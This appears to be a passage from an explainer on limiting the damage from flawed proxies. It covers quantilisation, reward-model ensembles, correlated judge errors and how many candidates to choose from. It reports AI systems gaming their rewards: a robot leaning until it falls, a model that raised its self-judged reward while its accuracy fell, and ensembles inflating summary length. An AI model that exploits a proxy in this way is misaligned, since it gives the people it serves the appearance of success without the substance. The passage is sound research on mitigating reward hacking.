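| Method, with two classifiers | Accuracy on the worst group |
|---|---|
| Ordinary ensemble | 34.8% |
| Ordinary ensemble, with labels used to choose one member | 36.0% |
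| DivDis | 82.4% |

The labels barely helped the ordinary ensemble, probably because both of its members relied on the background. DivDis did better with four labels than two other methods did with 128.

DivDis needs unlabelled images from the new setting, and each training step takes about twice as much computation as usual. It also did best on problems that Lee and colleagues had altered so that two explanations fitted the training data perfectly. On an unaltered benchmark of celebrity faces, its worst-group accuracy was 55.0%. A rival method reached 81.1% when the researchers tuned it with labels for each group, but only 40.6% when they tuned it on average accuracy. These tests used image and text classifiers with few heads, so they don't show how many labels it would take to choose among hundreds of programs or long answers.

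### Quantilisation

A designer with only one signal can still limit how much she relies on it. Jessica Taylor's method, quantilisation, starts from a trusted base distribution of actions, such as actions weighted by how likely a person would be to take them. A q-quantiliser ranks the actions by proxy score and draws at random from the top fraction q, so with q at 0.1 it draws from the top tenth.

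A quantiliser makes any action at most 1/q times as probable as it is in the base distribution. If hidden costs can't be negative, the expected cost is therefore also at most 1/q times that of the base distribution. MIRI, the research institute where Taylor was a fellow, summarises her work in *New paper* (2015) and gives limits of 10 times for q = 0.1 and 100 times for q = 0.01. No other strategy gives a better guarantee of this kind, and it holds even if nobody knows what the hidden costs are.

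Suppose one bridge design in 10,000 lacks supports it needs, so it would collapse but is also cheaper than any sound design. A design picked at random has a 0.01% chance of collapsing. One picked at random from the cheapest tenth has a 0.1% chance. The cheapest of 1,000 random designs has a 9.5% chance, and the cheapest of a million is almost certain to collapse.

As the rust resistance example showed, quantilisation reduces the harm from a bad proxy but also gives up some of the benefit of a good one. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) argues that such restraint limits an agent's planning everywhere and significantly reduces its performance, and does not expect the benefit to justify this loss.

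The guarantee is also only as good as the base distribution. *Embedded Agency* compares quantilisation to picking a random apple from a large heap with one rotten apple, but leaves open where a trusted heap would come from. A MAP-Elites archive is a poor substitute because each elite was selected for having the highest proxy score in its cell. If exploits fill a tenth of the occupied cells, a random elite has a 10% chance of being an exploit, however rare exploits were among the original candidates.

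MIRI also notes that ordinary quantilisers behave poorly in repeated games. One difficulty is that the limits multiply across choices. If an agent applies a 0.1-quantiliser separately to each of ten steps, a harmful sequence of actions could become up to ten billion times as likely as under the base distribution.

*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) proves that the guarantee can fail if the proxy underrates some actions without limit. The base distribution might then look acceptable on average only because a few hugely underrated actions offset terrible ones, and the quantiliser could pick mostly the terrible ones.

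Carey also tested quantilisers that learned from human demonstrations in three simulated tasks with flawed proxies. In one, the proxy rewarded a hopping robot for leaning forward, and a standard optimiser learned to lean until it fell over. The quantilisers did better than the optimiser in all three tasks. Compared with imitating all the demonstrations, imitating only the top 1% worked much better for the hopping robot, but the quantilisers did somewhat worse in the other two tasks. One of those was a pinball game, the only task in which the theoretical guarantee applied.

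### Ensembles of reward models

Another response to a faulty proxy is to use several reward models, in the hope that they make different mistakes. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) compared three ways of combining the models' scores. The simplest takes the mean, the worst-case rule takes the lowest score, and the third subtracts a multiple of the variance from the mean. In this invented example, one of five reward models overrates an exploit.

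| Answer | Scores | Mean | Lowest | Mean minus half the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit | 2, 2, 2, 2, 12 | 4 | 2 | −4 |
| Honest answer | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The mean favours the exploit, while the other two rules favour the honest answer.

Coste and colleagues followed Gao's set-up, using a large gold model to define true value. They trained five reward models on the same data, varying only the random seed. In a search over as many as 12,500 answers per prompt, the ensembles' final choices scored about 30% higher on the gold model than the average single reward model's choices. The advantage was about 75% when a quarter of the training labels were wrong. Neither cautious rule over-optimised in these searches, but averaging the models' scores did when the labels were noisy.

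Reinforcement learning was harder to control. The cautious rules reduced over-optimisation, but prevented it only when combined with a small KL penalty. With a single reward model, the penalty had to be 20 times larger, which noticeably reduced the final gold score.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) reached a less optimistic conclusion in *Helping or Herding?*, which used real human preferences. They trained five language models from scratch with different random seeds, then turned each into five reward models. All 25 were about equally accurate on data similar to their training data. But two reward models built from different language models picked different answers as the best of 16 more than half the time.

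Ensembles of reward models worked best at choosing summaries of Reddit posts when their members came from different starting models. A larger reward model scored their choices above ordinary outputs 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for ensembles whose members shared a starting model and 85.3% for single reward models.

Even the more varied ensembles had shared weaknesses. Reinforcement learning with one of them doubled the length of the summaries. An assistant trained to be helpful began to write about half its answers as lists, although only about 8% of those in the preference data were lists. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that optimisation moves answers far from the training data, where all the reward models can make the same mistake. When they do, they agree with each other, so penalising disagreement does not correct the mistake.

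Afrin and Shihab prove that the judges' scores alone can't reveal this kind of error. If every judge overrates long answers by the same amount, the scores look the same as if long answers really were better. Detecting the error requires outside evidence, such as a program that checks answers or a person who reads them. Another language model may not be enough. In Afrin and Shihab's tests, two outside judges from different model families had a rank correlation of 0.42 on maths answers but −0.21 on open-ended prompts, where they tended to rank answers in opposite orders.

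Adding more judges doesn't help much if they tend to make the same errors. If J equally accurate judges have an average error correlation of ρ, their mean is as accurate as that of

J/(1 + (J − 1)ρ)

independent judges. In one of Afrin and Shihab's panels, four judges were worth about 1.5. At the implied correlation of about 0.56, even an unlimited number would be worth only 1.8.

In their maths test, a weak panel of five judges usually failed to pick a correct answer even when one was available. A small language model wrote 32 answers to each problem, and only about 3% of its answers were correct. At least one of the 32 answers was correct for about 37% of the 120 test problems, but choosing the answer with the highest average score from the judges gave a correct answer for only 10%. This was better than a random choice and about three percentage points better than the average single judge.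 None of the more elaborate ways of combining the scores clearly did better than averaging them.

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that if a reward model's scores are close enough to true value on the starting model's answers, the gains from optimising it carry over to true value. Averaging the scores of several reward models can bring them closer to true value by cancelling independent errors, but it doesn't remove errors the models share. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model learned to solve maths problems with the average judgement of four language models, including itself, as its reward. Accuracy improved at first, but with longer training the reward kept rising while accuracy fell.

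Ensembles also take more compute to train and run, though their members can share much of it. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) used one network with three output heads, which produced gold scores similar to those from three full reward models. The network needed one pass through the training data, compared with three for each full model. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes other ways to reduce compute, such as averaging the parameters of several reward models into one.

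### What a larger set costs

Storage is usually the least demanding part of keeping alternatives. Neural networks take up more space than bridge designs or programs, but 1,000 separate copies of a model with 4 billion parameters would fill only about 8 terabytes at two bytes per parameter.

Evaluating many candidates can take a lot of time, especially if people do it. Coste and colleagues needed about 700 hours on a high-end graphics chip to generate and score 12,500 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, or about 0.2 seconds per answer. If a person spent one minute on each of those 12.5 million answers, it would take about a century of full-time work.

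Finding the best of 100 candidates by comparing two at a time takes at least 99 comparisons, because each of the other 99 must lose at least once. Ninety-nine comparisons are enough only if the person judging never makes a mistake. For noisy judgements, Aouad and colleagues analyse a procedure that compares every pair once and chooses the candidate with the largest share of wins. Its choice gets closer to the best available as the set grows, but 100 candidates require 4,950 comparisons.

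Proving that a judge is good enough also takes a lot of data. Afrin and Shihab devised a test that puts an upper limit on how much true value a judge's choice could lose. With 80 pairs of maths answers, the limit was too loose to be useful, and they estimate that a useful one would need about 100,000 pairs.

A larger set can also make the choice worse, because it gives a weak judge more chances to pick an exploit. Suppose a judge's scores correlate at 0.5 with true value among honest candidates. One candidate in 100 is an exploit, which the judge always ranks first even though it is 3 standard deviations worse than the average honest candidate.

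| Candidates to choose from | Chance of at least one exploit | Expected true value if there is no exploit | Expected true value overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3% | 0.42 | 0.32 |
| 10 | 10% | 0.77 | 0.41 |
| 30 | 26% | 1.02 | −0.03 |
| 100 | 63% | 1.25 | −1.44 |

With this judge, the best number of candidates is about seven. Choosing from 100 is much worse than picking one at random, even though the judge is useful when none of the candidates is an exploit. If a separate check caught nine out of ten exploits before they reached the judge, the expected true value of a choice from 100 would rise from −1.44 to about 0.85. In this case, someone with a large archive would gain far more from adding the check than from adding candidates.
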